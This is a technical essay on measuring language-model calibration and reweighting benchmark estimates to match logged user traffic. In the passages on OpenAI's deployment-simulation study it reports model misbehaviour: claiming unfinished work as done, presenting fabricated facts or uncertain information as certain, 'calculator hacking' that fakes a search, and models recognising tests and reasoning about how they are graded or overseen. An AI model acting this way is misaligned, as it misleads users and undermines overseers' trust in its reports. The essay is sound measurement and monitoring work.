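# Reweighting calibration estimates to match the questions a language model will be asked in use

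## What a calibration figure measures and why it depends on the questions asked

Calibration is how closely a language model's confidence in its answers matches how often those answers are correct. A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to an answer being correct, whether the model states it in words or researchers read it from the model's outputs. Developers use confidence to decide which answers to accept and which to send to a person for review. If answers given with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time, a developer who accepts them lets through twice as many errors as planned.

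Researchers usually measure calibration on a benchmark, a set of questions with known answers. The queries a model receives in use differ from the benchmark in topic, difficulty, and the share that have no answer. For a calibration claim about those queries, they are the target population, and the benchmark is what the statistical literature calls the source. The same model's calibration can differ considerably between the two. Reweighting tries to correct for the difference by counting some benchmark questions more heavily than others.

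### The calibration curve, ECE and the Brier score

A calibration curve shows accuracy as a function of confidence. Answers are grouped into bins by confidence (0.7 to 0.8, 0.8 to 0.9 and so on), and each point on the curve gives the share correct in one bin. With confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, a calibrated model's curve is the diagonal and an overconfident model's curve runs below it. The axes are worth checking, because *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes points above the diagonal as overconfident, which is right only if the axes are swapped.

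Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number:

ECE = sum over bins b of (n(b) / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n(b) is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, acc(b) is the share correct in the bin and conf(b) is the bin's mean confidence. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average, with each bin weighted by its number of answers. The choice of bins affects the result, and *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) notes that no default is best everywhere. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses ten equal-width bins, and *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) adds an eleventh for answers with a confidence of exactly 1. Because ECE takes absolute values, it doesn't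 show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so both 2026 papers also report mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model.

The Brier score needs no bins:

Brier = (1 / n) × sum over answers i of (p(i) − y(i))²

where p(i) is the confidence in answer i and y(i) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. An answer at 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if right and 0.64 if wrong. A model gets its lowest expected score by reporting its true probability of being correct, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. The Brier score mixes two things, though: how closely confidence matches accuracy, and how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. When ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied on a Brier score of 0.103. Gemini was right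 more often (82.7% against 76.0%) and had the higher ECE (0.086 against 0.069), although that last difference is no larger than Gemini's own variation between runs.

### Why the figure changes with the questions

All these measures are averages over whatever answers went into them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, who study language models that grade other models' answers, write calibration error so that the dependence is visible. In slightly simplified notation, with D for the distribution of questions and S for confidence:

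CE(D) = average over D of |(accuracy at confidence S, in D) − S|

The question distribution D determines both how often a model expresses each level of confidence and how accurate it is at that level. One paper describes calibration as "local to a distribution, not an intrinsic property of the judge". A calibration figure therefore describes a model's calibration on a particular question set.

Suppose a model answers questions from two domains, A and B, and look only at the answers it gives at a confidence of 0.8. In A it is right on 90% of them, in B on 60%. If two thirds of the answers at 0.8 come from A, accuracy at that confidence is

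2/3 × 0.90 + 1/3 × 0.60 = 0.80

and the model looks calibrated. If only one third come from A, accuracy is 1/3 × 0.90 + 2/3 × 0.60 = 0.70, and the same model is overconfident by ten points.

| Share of A among answers at 0.8 | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | −10 points | 0.10 |
| Two thirds | 80% | 0 | 0.16 |
| One third | 70% | +10 points | 0.22 |
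| None | 60% | +20 points | 0.28 |

The relevant shares are each domain's share of the answers at 0.8, which can differ from its share of all questions. If the model reports 0.8 twice as often in A as in B, a benchmark split evenly between the domains gives the result in the two-thirds row.

In that row the gap is zero, although the model's confidence is off by 10 points in one domain and by 20 in the opposite direction in the other. *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2024) uses a split of the Brier score that measures such hidden errors. The score is the sum of calibration loss, grouping loss and an irreducible remainder. Calibration loss is the squared distance between confidence and the accuracy at that confidence, and grouping loss is the variance of the true chances of success around that accuracy. If the model has the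 same chance of success on every question within a domain, the two-thirds mix gives 0 + 0.02 + 0.14 = 0.16 and the one-third mix gives 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.19 = 0.22. The grouping loss was therefore already 0.02 on the benchmark where the model looked calibrated. If accuracy at confidence 0.8 had been the same in both domains, changing their shares would not have moved the calibration curve at that point.

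Chen and colleagues asked Mistral-7B, a small open model from 2023, for the birth dates of 5,000 people and used the consistency of its repeated answers as its confidence. The pooled calibration curve lay close to the diagonal, which indicates good calibration overall. When they split the results by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for American and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people.

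Newer systems show the same cancelling. *Zuse* (Imam, 2026) reports a pooled ECE of 0.016 for a model that returns probabilities over fixed options, tested on 11 data sets in European languages. Averaging the ECE of each data set, weighted by size, gives 0.035. With the same bins, this average can never be lower than the pooled figure, so only the size of the difference is informative, and some of it may be noise from having fewer questions in each bin. But the gap between confidence and accuracy ranges from −7 to +9 points across the data sets, and models of all three sizes are overconfident on knowledge questions and underconfident on grammar judgements. These are the developer's own results, mostly from single training runs, on data that was also used to choose the model.

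Michael and colleagues provide the closest published counterpart to the two-domain example. They tested 11 somewhat older models on six question sets. On reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had an average confidence of 84% and answered 98% correctly. On logic questions from the LSAT, the law school equivalent, its average confidence was 81% and it answered 42% correctly. Only 86 LSAT questions remained after cleaning, but a 39-point gap is far too large to be explained by the small sample. On a test with three SAT questions for every LSAT question, the model's average confidence and accuracy would both have been about 83%, within half a point of each other.

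How well calibrated a model is on LSAT questions, compared with other questions, depends on the model. GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.50 on LSAT questions and 0.08 on BoolQ, a set of true-or-false trivia, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.01 on LSAT questions and 0.15 on BoolQ.

Question difficulty accounts for much of the pattern. Michael and colleagues find that confidence falls less than accuracy as questions get harder. They asked models to guess a person's age at death to within a given number of years. With the narrowest margin, the models' average confidence was 34% and their true chance of success was 10%. With the widest, their confidence was 81% and their chance of success was 92%. A benchmark with harder questions than the model gets in use will therefore tend to overstate its overconfidence, and an easier benchmark will tend to understate it.

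Benchmark writers often choose the proportion of each type of question for convenience alone. For example, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 50 questions for each of four categories, so a quarter of their set is questions that nobody can answer without prior access to the fact, such as the colour of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Equal proportions are a sensible way to look for different kinds of failure, but users have no reason to ask questions in those proportions.

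### Three kinds of shift

The correction that works depends on what differs between the benchmark and the target. Let X be a question with its recorded features (topic, length, language), Y whether the answer is correct, and S confidence, as before.

*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines **covariate shift** as a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays fixed. Here, that means the mix of questions changes but the chance of a correct answer to any given question does not. For example, a benchmark might be half school mathematics and half programming, while the users of a coding assistant ask almost only about programming. The example of domains A and B is also covariate shift. Reweighting can correct for this shift because the benchmark already has the right accuracy for each kind of question, and only the proportions are wrong. This works only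 if there is overlap, meaning that every kind of question in the target also occurs in the benchmark.

Under **label shift**, the share of correct answers (the base rate, P(Y)) changes, but the distribution of confidence among correct answers and among wrong ones, P(S | Y), stays the same. For example, after a product launch, an assistant that answers from a company's manuals may get many more questions that the manuals do not cover, and answer them wrongly with the same spread of confidence as in its earlier mistakes. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 benchmark answers were correct, and that the assistant gave a confidence of 0.8 to 40% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. At 0.8 there were then 200 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, an accuracy of 80%. If only 250 of 1,000 answers in use are correct, the same percentages give 100 correct and 75 wrong, and accuracy at 0.8 drops to 57%.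 González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) note in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* that a classifier cannot in general be calibrated on two samples that differ in this way. They also list other names for label shift, including prior probability shift and target shift.

**Conditional shift**, often called concept shift, is a change in P(Y | X), the chance of a correct answer given a question's recorded features. In the pure case, the mix of questions, P(X), stays fixed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives an example with identical prompts. One language model grades another's answers, and the second model starts to write in a different style, such as at greater length. If the grader gives longer answers higher scores, scores rise without any gain in quality, and a score of 0.8 now corresponds to worse answers than before.

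Weighting does not help when the mix of questions stays the same but the model's accuracy on them changes. Afrin and Shihab construct an extreme case in which a model gives half its answers a confidence of 1/4 and the other half 3/4. On the source, it is calibrated, so the accuracies of the two halves are also 1/4 and 3/4. On the target, the confidences are the same but the two accuracies are swapped. Overall accuracy is still one half, but calibration error rises from 0 to 0.5. *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of systems that answer only when they are confident enough, makes the same point about weights, since comparing two identical mixes gives no corrective signal. In its experiments, new labels restored precision to 0.913 under a mild conditional shift, but the system then answered only about half as many queries.

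Whether a change counts as covariate or conditional shift can depend on which features of the questions the benchmark records. Suppose users ask harder questions in domain B than the benchmark contains. If the benchmark records difficulty, this is covariate shift, and reweighting can correct for it. If it records only the domain, the same change looks like a drop in the model's accuracy on B, which is conditional shift.

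### Ranking is not calibration

A model can tend to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones and still attach the wrong probabilities to them. The usual measure of this ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A ranking no better than chance scores 0.5, and the maximum of 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

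AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to them does not change it. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that such a function preserves both the order of scores and any ties. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 0.9 confidence and is right on 90% of those, and gives the other half at 0.6 and is right on 60%. Its ECE is 0 and its AUROC is 0.70. Squaring every confidence changes the reported values to 0.81 and 0.36, but the model is still right 90% and 60% of the time. Its ECE rises to 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.165, while its AUROC stays at 0.70. A stable AUROC on new traffic therefore does not show that answers given at 0.8 confidence are still right 80% of the time.

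A model can also be well calibrated when its confidence does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that guesses at random on four-option questions and reports 25% every time is calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports a similar result for the language model Jais. A one-parameter rescaling moved nearly all of the model's confidences close to its overall accuracy, which made ECE small, but AUROC stayed between 0.58 and 0.60.

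The terms also vary between papers. Geng and colleagues call the ranking relative confidence and the probability absolute confidence, but *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for the ranking alone. Reweighting a ranking figure estimates how well the model ranks its answers to the target questions, but not how often the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

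### The order of the work

Applying a benchmark figure to other questions starts with defining the target queries and using logged traffic to estimate their mix. Weighting the benchmark's categories or individual questions to match that mix corrects for covariate shift where the two sets overlap. If the share of answerable questions also differs, a base-rate correction is needed, which relies on the label-shift assumption. Both corrections produce a number even when their assumptions fail, so the assumptions need to be checked, for example by seeing whether a handful of benchmark questions carries most of the weight. Conditional shift can pass all such checks, and detecting it requires grading the model's answers to a sample of the target queries.

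## Defining the target population from logged traffic

A calibration claim has to be about a definite set of queries. One week of logs can yield several target populations, so "what our users ask" is too vague a definition. The developer has to choose the unit to count, the product, the time window, and a rule for deciding which queries have checkable answers.

### Choosing what to count

The unit of the target population can be a query, a conversation, a user or a single factual claim inside an answer. Suppose 30 people use an assistant in one week. Ten are programmers, who each send 40 queries over two conversations. The other 20 each send ten tax questions and open a new conversation for every question. The model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 90% of the programming questions and 60% of the tax questions, the same accuracies as in domains A and B earlier.

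| Unit | Share about programming | Accuracy at 0.8 | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 400 of 600 (67%) | 80% | 0 |
| User | 10 of 30 (33%) | 70% | +10 points |
| Conversation | 20 of 220 (9%) | 63% | +17 points |

Every row uses the same answers with different weights. To count by user, the developer divides each query's weight by the number of queries its user sent, so a programmer's query counts 1/40 and a tax question counts 1/10.

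A developer who accepts answers automatically and wants to know how many errors will get through should count by query, because each query can produce a separate error. Counting by user suits claims about a typical person's experience, since a few heavy users would otherwise dominate the estimate. Counting by conversation makes sense where success depends on the whole exchange, as in customer support.

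Long answers contain many factual claims, so the target population can be defined as whole answers or as individual claims. If ten claims are each right 95% of the time, independently of one another, all ten are right only 60% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's published document on the model's tests and risks, reports results for both units. On conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but its responses, which made more claims each, contained an error only 3% less often. Confidence in a whole answer and confidence in one claim therefore need separate calibration figures.

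A product includes the model, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools and the conversation so far. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), ChatGPT has web browsing on by default, but many API queries do not use it. A model that can search the web may easily answer a question about last month's news that it could not answer otherwise. The developer therefore needs to either define a separate target for each product or record tool access as a feature of every query. Otherwise a change in tools will look like conditional shift.

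A long time window gives more queries and evens out seasonal swings, while a short, recent one is probably closer to what users will ask next.

The last choice is which queries belong in the target population. Calibration is only defined for answers that can be right or wrong, which rules out requests such as one for a birthday poem. Questions that the assistant cannot answer still belong in it, because users ask them and any substantive answer to them is wrong.

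Dropping the queries that a grader can't check can change the mix a lot. Out of 1,000 logged queries, 600 might be requests for help with writing and 400 might be factual questions. If a grader can check 5% of the writing requests and 90% of the factual questions, the target population contains 30 writing requests and 360 factual questions. Writing requests then fall from 60% of traffic to 8% of the target, and a calibration estimate for those 390 queries doesn't measure calibration on the other 610.

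### How far a benchmark can be from traffic

OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gives error rates for the same models on two sets of questions. The first set is prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, answered with browsing on. An accompanying OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows those results. The second is SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, answered without web access.

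| Model | Claims wrong, production-like prompts | Responses with a major error, production-like prompts | Questions answered wrongly, SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 40% |
| OpenAI o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 52% |

For gpt-5-thinking the rates differ by a factor of nine. The question mix can't take all the credit, because browsing, the unit and the grading method differ too. A language model with web access graded the production-like answers, and human checkers agreed with it on only 75% of the claims they looked at. (OpenAI inspected the disagreements and thought the grader was usually the one that had correctly found an error.)

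The improvement from one model to the next also differs between benchmark and production-like prompts. On production-like prompts, gpt-5-thinking made 65% fewer wrong claims than o3, but on SimpleQA its rate of wrong answers was only 13% lower. A developer who had only the SimpleQA results would have badly misjudged both the error rate in use and the improvement. These figures are error rates without confidence estimates, so they don't show how calibration differs between the two sets of prompts.

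Some later cards lack this pairing. The hallucination section of OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, uses production-like prompts but not SimpleQA. The same sections for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cover only conversations that users had flagged for errors.

### What logs supply without labels

Logged queries are enough to estimate the mix of topics, because a classifier can sort them. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI used a language model to pick out prompts in five areas, such as tax and current events. It found that fewer than 1% of claims in each area were wrong when browsing was on.

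Logs of ordinary chats seldom contain a confidence for each answer, and the replies in them may come from an older model. The developer therefore reruns the current model on the logged queries and records its confidence in each answer. The rerun gives two of the terms in the ECE formula, each bin's share of answers, n(b) / n, and its mean confidence, conf(b), but not acc(b), the share of those answers that are correct.

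Suppose the model gave half its benchmark answers a confidence of 0.9 and was right on 85% of them, and gave the other half 0.6 and was right on 60%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. On logged queries, it gives 60% of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the rest 0.6. If accuracy at each confidence is the same as on the benchmark, ECE in use is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. If accuracy at 0.9 falls to 70% and accuracy at 0.6 is unchanged, ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. The logs look the same in both cases, so only grading a sample of the answers can tell which case applies.

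User complaints are a poor substitute for grades because people flag only the errors they notice and don't flag answers that were fine. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its flagged conversations are meant to capture cases prone to error, so error rates on them should be much higher than in production. Sets of logged prompts that developers keep because earlier models failed on them also have the wrong mix of questions, even though they come from real traffic.

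### Eliciting confidence as the product does

A rerun is useful only if it produces the same kind of confidence as the product. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much the surrounding prompt affects token confidence, which is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens (pieces of text) in its answer. They used five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question sets, for 20 combinations. For each question, they kept the model's answer, stated confidence and grade fixed, and varied only the text before the answer when measuring token confidence.

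Mean token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and the probability that the guess was right. The models looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. Average ECE, which ignores the direction of the error, changed only from 0.309 to 0.308.

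The ranking of answers by confidence also changed, with average AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. A developer who measures confidence with one prompt and uses it with another therefore cannot correct the mismatch by rescaling the scores.

The wording of the request caused most of this effect. Adding an instruction to give only a short guess had a large effect, even though it didn't mention confidence, while moving "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply had little. A product's system prompt is full of instructions about style and length that have nothing to do with confidence either, and these could have a similar effect.

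Kim and Kang also found the effect in four larger models, the biggest with 72 billion parameters. They did not test the large commercial models, and their main result is about token confidence. In a smaller check of stated confidence, the figure changed when they wrote the same correct answer in a different form. I would not apply their exact numbers to a current assistant, but the safe procedure is still to use the product's own system prompt, conversation history, tools and confidence request for both the benchmark run and the rerun on logs.

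### Forecasting a new model's behaviour from old conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which tested how well old traffic predicts what a new model will do. It measured how often models misbehave, for example by claiming to have finished work they had not done. It did not measure calibration, but its results are relevant because a calibration estimate also has to use logged queries in place of queries that users have not sent yet.

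The researchers sampled user messages uniformly at random from conversations with an earlier model and kept each conversation up to the chosen message. The new model then wrote the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind was the forecast. After the release, they ran the same graders on real traffic to get the actual rates. Long conversations count for more than short ones because the sampling is by message.

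One study analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The study excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, traffic from the Enterprise version, the API and the coding tool Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. Its estimates are most representative of the remaining traffic.

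Across three releases, predicted and realized rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, and forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the realized rates. The correlation makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were. Realized rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, so a forecast could be several times too low and still fall in roughly the right part of that range. Tripling every forecast would also leave the correlation unchanged.

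A much simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model, did about as well as simulation. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would do better. For GPT-5.4, simulation had the lower error score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). Many rates had barely changed between models, and the simulation had its own biases. Simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This split is limited evidence for simulation, because nobody knows before release which rates will change, and the no-change forecast is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in the first group.

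Simulation was also a less accurate predictor than the previous model's rate in the two categories closest to calibration. For concealing uncertainty, which means presenting uncertain information as certain, the forecast was 339 cases per 100,000 replies, the realized rate was 247, and the previous model's rate was 244. For fabricated facts, where the model's reasoning indicates that a claim is untrue but the reply presents it as true, the forecast was 127, the realized rate was 322, and the previous model's rate was 268.

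Simulation did better than OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were ties on extremist content, where those prompts had produced no failures from any model. Both methods use real traffic, so the comparison suggests that a uniform sample predicts rates in use better than a selection of hard cases does.

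### Separating a wrong setup from a wrong query mix

The forecast for GPT-5.4 could go wrong because the old conversations differed from the new ones, or because the test setup differed from the live product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also reran GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Write r(old) for its rate when rerun on GPT-5.2 conversations, r(own) for its rate when rerun on its own, and r(live) for its rate in production. Then

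r(old) / r(live) = [r(old) / r(own)] × [r(own) / r(live)]

The first factor on the right is prefix error, which comes from the change in conversations. The second is environment error, which comes from the change in setup. The two can cancel, so if the old conversations halve the rate and the setup doubles it, the forecast is exactly right despite both errors.

Environment error caused most of the biggest forecasting misses. The worst was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The actual rate was 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the forecast of 1.7. With a perfect setup, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was a sampling pipeline that differed from the one in production, and they have since changed it.

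The same split applies to calibration. Reweighting can correct a wrong query mix, at least under covariate shift, but it can't correct a wrong setup, such as a confidence prompt that the product doesn't use. If the product records confidence, a developer can look for setup errors without labels by rerunning the model on recent queries from the product and comparing the new confidences with the recorded ones. A clear difference means the setup is wrong, since the queries and the model are the same. The factor of 2.5 should not be applied to calibration, because it describes rare misbehaviour and calibration depends on all the answers.

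### How quickly the mix goes out of date

Rates of misbehaviour also changed while the same model was in service. The median week-to-week variation within a deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although for the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. Changes in what users asked may explain some of the weekly variation, as may updates to system prompts during a deployment.

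Williams and colleagues sampled old conversations from a long window, which for GPT-5.2 ran from 11 December to 31 January, but later thought the most recent traffic might have been a better choice. To choose a window for a calibration target, a developer can compute the topic shares and the confidence distribution for each week. If they are steady, a long window gives more data and still represents current traffic. If they drift, the latest weeks are a better guide, and the date of the window should appear next to the calibration figure.

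OpenAI used the same method for GPT-5.5. The company cautions that both the traffic and its processing of that traffic drift over time, and that the estimates sometimes have significant biases.

### Public conversations as a stand-in for private logs

Outside researchers rarely have access to a developer's logs, but they can use public data sets such as WildChat. It contains conversations from 2023 and 2024, collected by giving people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to have their transcripts published. Williams and colleagues had three newer models rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the resulting rates with production rates. The WildChat estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private conversations.

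WildChat did worse than those factors might suggest on a simpler task, picking the better of two models. Choices based on it were correct 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its data come from ChatGPT users, so it may represent other developers' traffic less well, and it is of little use for assistants that work through long tasks with tools.

WildChat can supply a rough topic mix when no logs are available, but people used chatbots differently in 2023, and users who accepted free access in exchange for letting their conversations be published are not a random sample. An outside researcher is better off computing the calibration estimate under several plausible mixes and reporting the range.

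### Whether the model can tell a test from a user

Benchmark questions are often easy to distinguish from the questions users ask. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The distinguishing features were mostly in the format, such as exam-style wording.

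If a model answers more carefully or states its confidence differently when a question looks like an exam, its accuracy at a given confidence will differ between the benchmark and real use, and reweighting the benchmark questions will not correct the difference. The study did not test for this effect, but it contains some evidence that recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the detector labelled 99.9% of conversations as tests, but the model reasoned about how it would be graded or overseen in only 1.5% of them. It did so in 76% of conversations in the tests for cheating. The problem may therefore affect plain question-and-answer benchmarks less than tests of a model's conduct.

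Rerunning the model on logged queries avoids most of the cues that distinguish a test from real use, provided that the request for confidence is also part of the product. If that request appears only in the test, it could itself be such a cue.

### Users and queries missing from the logs

Logged traffic leaves out queries from users who opt out of data collection and from business customers whose conversations the developer may not be able to read. Suppose that 20% of traffic is missing, and that two thirds of the logged queries are about programming and the rest about tax. If none of the missing queries are about programming, programming makes up 0.8 × 2/3 = 53% of all traffic. If all of them are, it makes up 53% + 20% = 73%. With the accuracies used above, accuracy at a confidence of 0.8 is between 76% and 82%, so the model is between four points overconfident and two points underconfident.

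That range assumes the missing users ask about the same two topics and that the model is as accurate for them as for everyone else. If either assumption is doubtful, the developer can restrict the claim to users whose logs are available, as Williams and colleagues did. The narrower claim is easier to defend, but it does not help a business customer whose traffic was not in the sample.

Privacy filters change the queries. A question about a named person may become unanswerable once the filter removes the name, so the target population would appear to contain more unanswerable questions than it does. OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-5.5. The measured rate of fabricated facts went up, and the company suspected that removing identifying details was causing false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other. Developers whose privacy rules allow it should compare confidence on a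 small set of queries before and after filtering.

Finally, the user messages in a logged conversation depend on the old model's replies. A user's third message may correct a mistake that the new model would not have made. Williams and colleagues held the logged messages fixed and generated only one new reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates.

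Slower changes are harder to simulate. People who find that a new model is good at tax questions will ask it more of them, and probably harder ones. This changes the mix of questions, and therefore the calibration figure, even though the model is no worse at any subject. Williams and colleagues therefore warn against treating their results as evidence about large jumps in what a model can do. After such a jump, a mix estimated from old logs is provisional, and the developer should estimate it again once people have used the new model for a few weeks.

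## Reweighting by question category

The simplest way to apply a benchmark figure to a different mix of questions is to weight each category of benchmark question by its share of the target queries. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. A pollster whose sample contains too many pensioners gives each pensioner less weight and everyone else more. For a language model, the categories, or strata, might be topics, languages or levels of difficulty.

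### Computing the estimate

The developer first sorts the benchmark questions and the logged queries into the same strata, with the same definitions and the same classifier. The share of logged queries in stratum k is its target share, t(k). The benchmark supplies three numbers for each stratum k and confidence bin b: the share of the stratum's answers that fall in the bin, s(k, b), their accuracy, acc(k, b), and their mean confidence, conf(k, b). The developer then adds up the strata within each bin:

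correct(b) = sum over strata k of t(k) × s(k, b) × acc(k, b)

expected(b) = sum over strata k of t(k) × s(k, b) × conf(k, b)

Here correct(b) is the share of all target answers that are in bin b and correct, and expected(b) is what that share would be if the model were calibrated. Only then comes the absolute value:

ECE in the target = sum over bins b of |expected(b) − correct(b)|

This is the same ECE as before, because a bin's gap multiplied by its share of answers is the difference between these two quantities.

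The estimate assumes that, within each stratum, the model's confidence has the same distribution in both populations and its accuracy at each confidence level is the same. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) shows that covariate shift and overlap are enough for this kind of correction. Neither condition requires the model's predictions to be right, so the method also works for badly calibrated models.

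### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 200 everyday questions and 800 obscure ones, and the model uses only two confidence levels, 0.9 and 0.5. Everyday questions make up 70% of the target queries. Each everyday benchmark question therefore gets an importance weight of 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5, and each obscure one gets 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375.

| Stratum and confidence | Benchmark answers | Correct | Weighted answers | Weighted correct |
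|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday, 0.9 | 160 | 152 (95%) | 560 | 532 |
| Everyday, 0.5 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 140 | 84 |
| Obscure, 0.9 | 320 | 240 (75%) | 120 | 90 |
| Obscure, 0.5 | 480 | 192 (40%) | 180 | 72 |

On the benchmark, the model gave 480 answers at 0.9 confidence and got 392 right, 40 fewer than the 432 expected of a calibrated model. It gave the other 520 answers at 0.5 confidence and got 216 right, 44 fewer than the expected 260. ECE is therefore (40 + 44) / 1,000, or 8.4 percentage points.

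With the target weights, 680 answers are at 0.9, of which 612 should be right and 622 are. Of the 320 answers at 0.5, 160 should be right and 156 are. ECE is (10 + 4) / 1,000, or 1.4 points.

Averaging the ECEs of the strata, weighted by their target shares, overstates the pooled ECE here. Everyday questions have an ECE of 6 points and obscure questions 12, so the average is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 12 = 7.8 points. The pooled ECE is lower because the model is underconfident on everyday questions and overconfident on obscure ones at both levels of confidence, and these errors largely cancel when the strata share a bin.

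The shortcut does work for measures that are plain means over answers. The Brier score is 0.090 on everyday questions and 0.234 on obscure ones, so in the target it is 0.7 × 0.090 + 0.3 × 0.234 = 0.133, compared with 0.205 on the benchmark. The same averaging works for mean confidence minus accuracy.

### What the 1.4 points hide

The low ECE applies to the whole mix of questions, and few users ask exactly that mix. On everyday questions, the model's mean confidence is 82% and its accuracy is 88%. On obscure questions, its mean confidence is 66% and its accuracy is 54%. A developer who accepts every answer with 0.9 confidence would expect one in ten to be wrong, but a quarter of the accepted answers to obscure questions are wrong. For a person who asks only obscure questions, the model's ECE is 12 points. The figure of 7.8 points, though wrong as an estimate of the pooled ECE, is useful here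 because it measures how far confidence is from accuracy within a typical query's own stratum.

The cancellation also depends on each category's share of the target. If everyday questions made up 50% of the target instead of 70%, ECE would be 3.0 points. If they made up 90%, it would be 4.2 points.

Recalibrating the model on the unweighted benchmark would make its calibration worse in the target. Its benchmark accuracy was 82% at a confidence of 0.9 and 42% at 0.5, so a developer might replace those confidences with 0.82 and 0.42. This would reduce ECE on the benchmark to zero, but in the target the model would be underconfident at both levels, and its ECE would rise from 1.4 to 9.0 points. Steingrimsson and colleagues warn that choosing between models or settings by their performance on source data can cause the same problem, and they recommend weighting at that stage too.

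### Choosing strata

A feature is worth stratifying by only if the model's errors vary with it and its distribution differs between the benchmark (the source) and the target. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a feature that meets the first requirement a prediction error modifier. For squared error, Z is a modifier if the average of (outcome − prediction)² in the source varies with Z. In their example, errors grow with a single feature and the target contains more of its high values, so the source estimate is too optimistic.

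The definition depends on the measure of performance, and squared error can be the same in two strata that differ in calibration. An answer with a confidence of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the Brier sum whether it is right or wrong. In the worked example, the answers at 0.5 therefore have the same squared error in both strata, although 60% are right in one and 40% in the other. To find strata for a calibration estimate, a developer should compare confidence minus accuracy across values of the feature, separately at each confidence level.

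Topic, language, length and the need for recent information are natural ways to categorize questions. Questions can also be grouped by whether they are answerable, but this is hard to determine from a log and needs its own correction.

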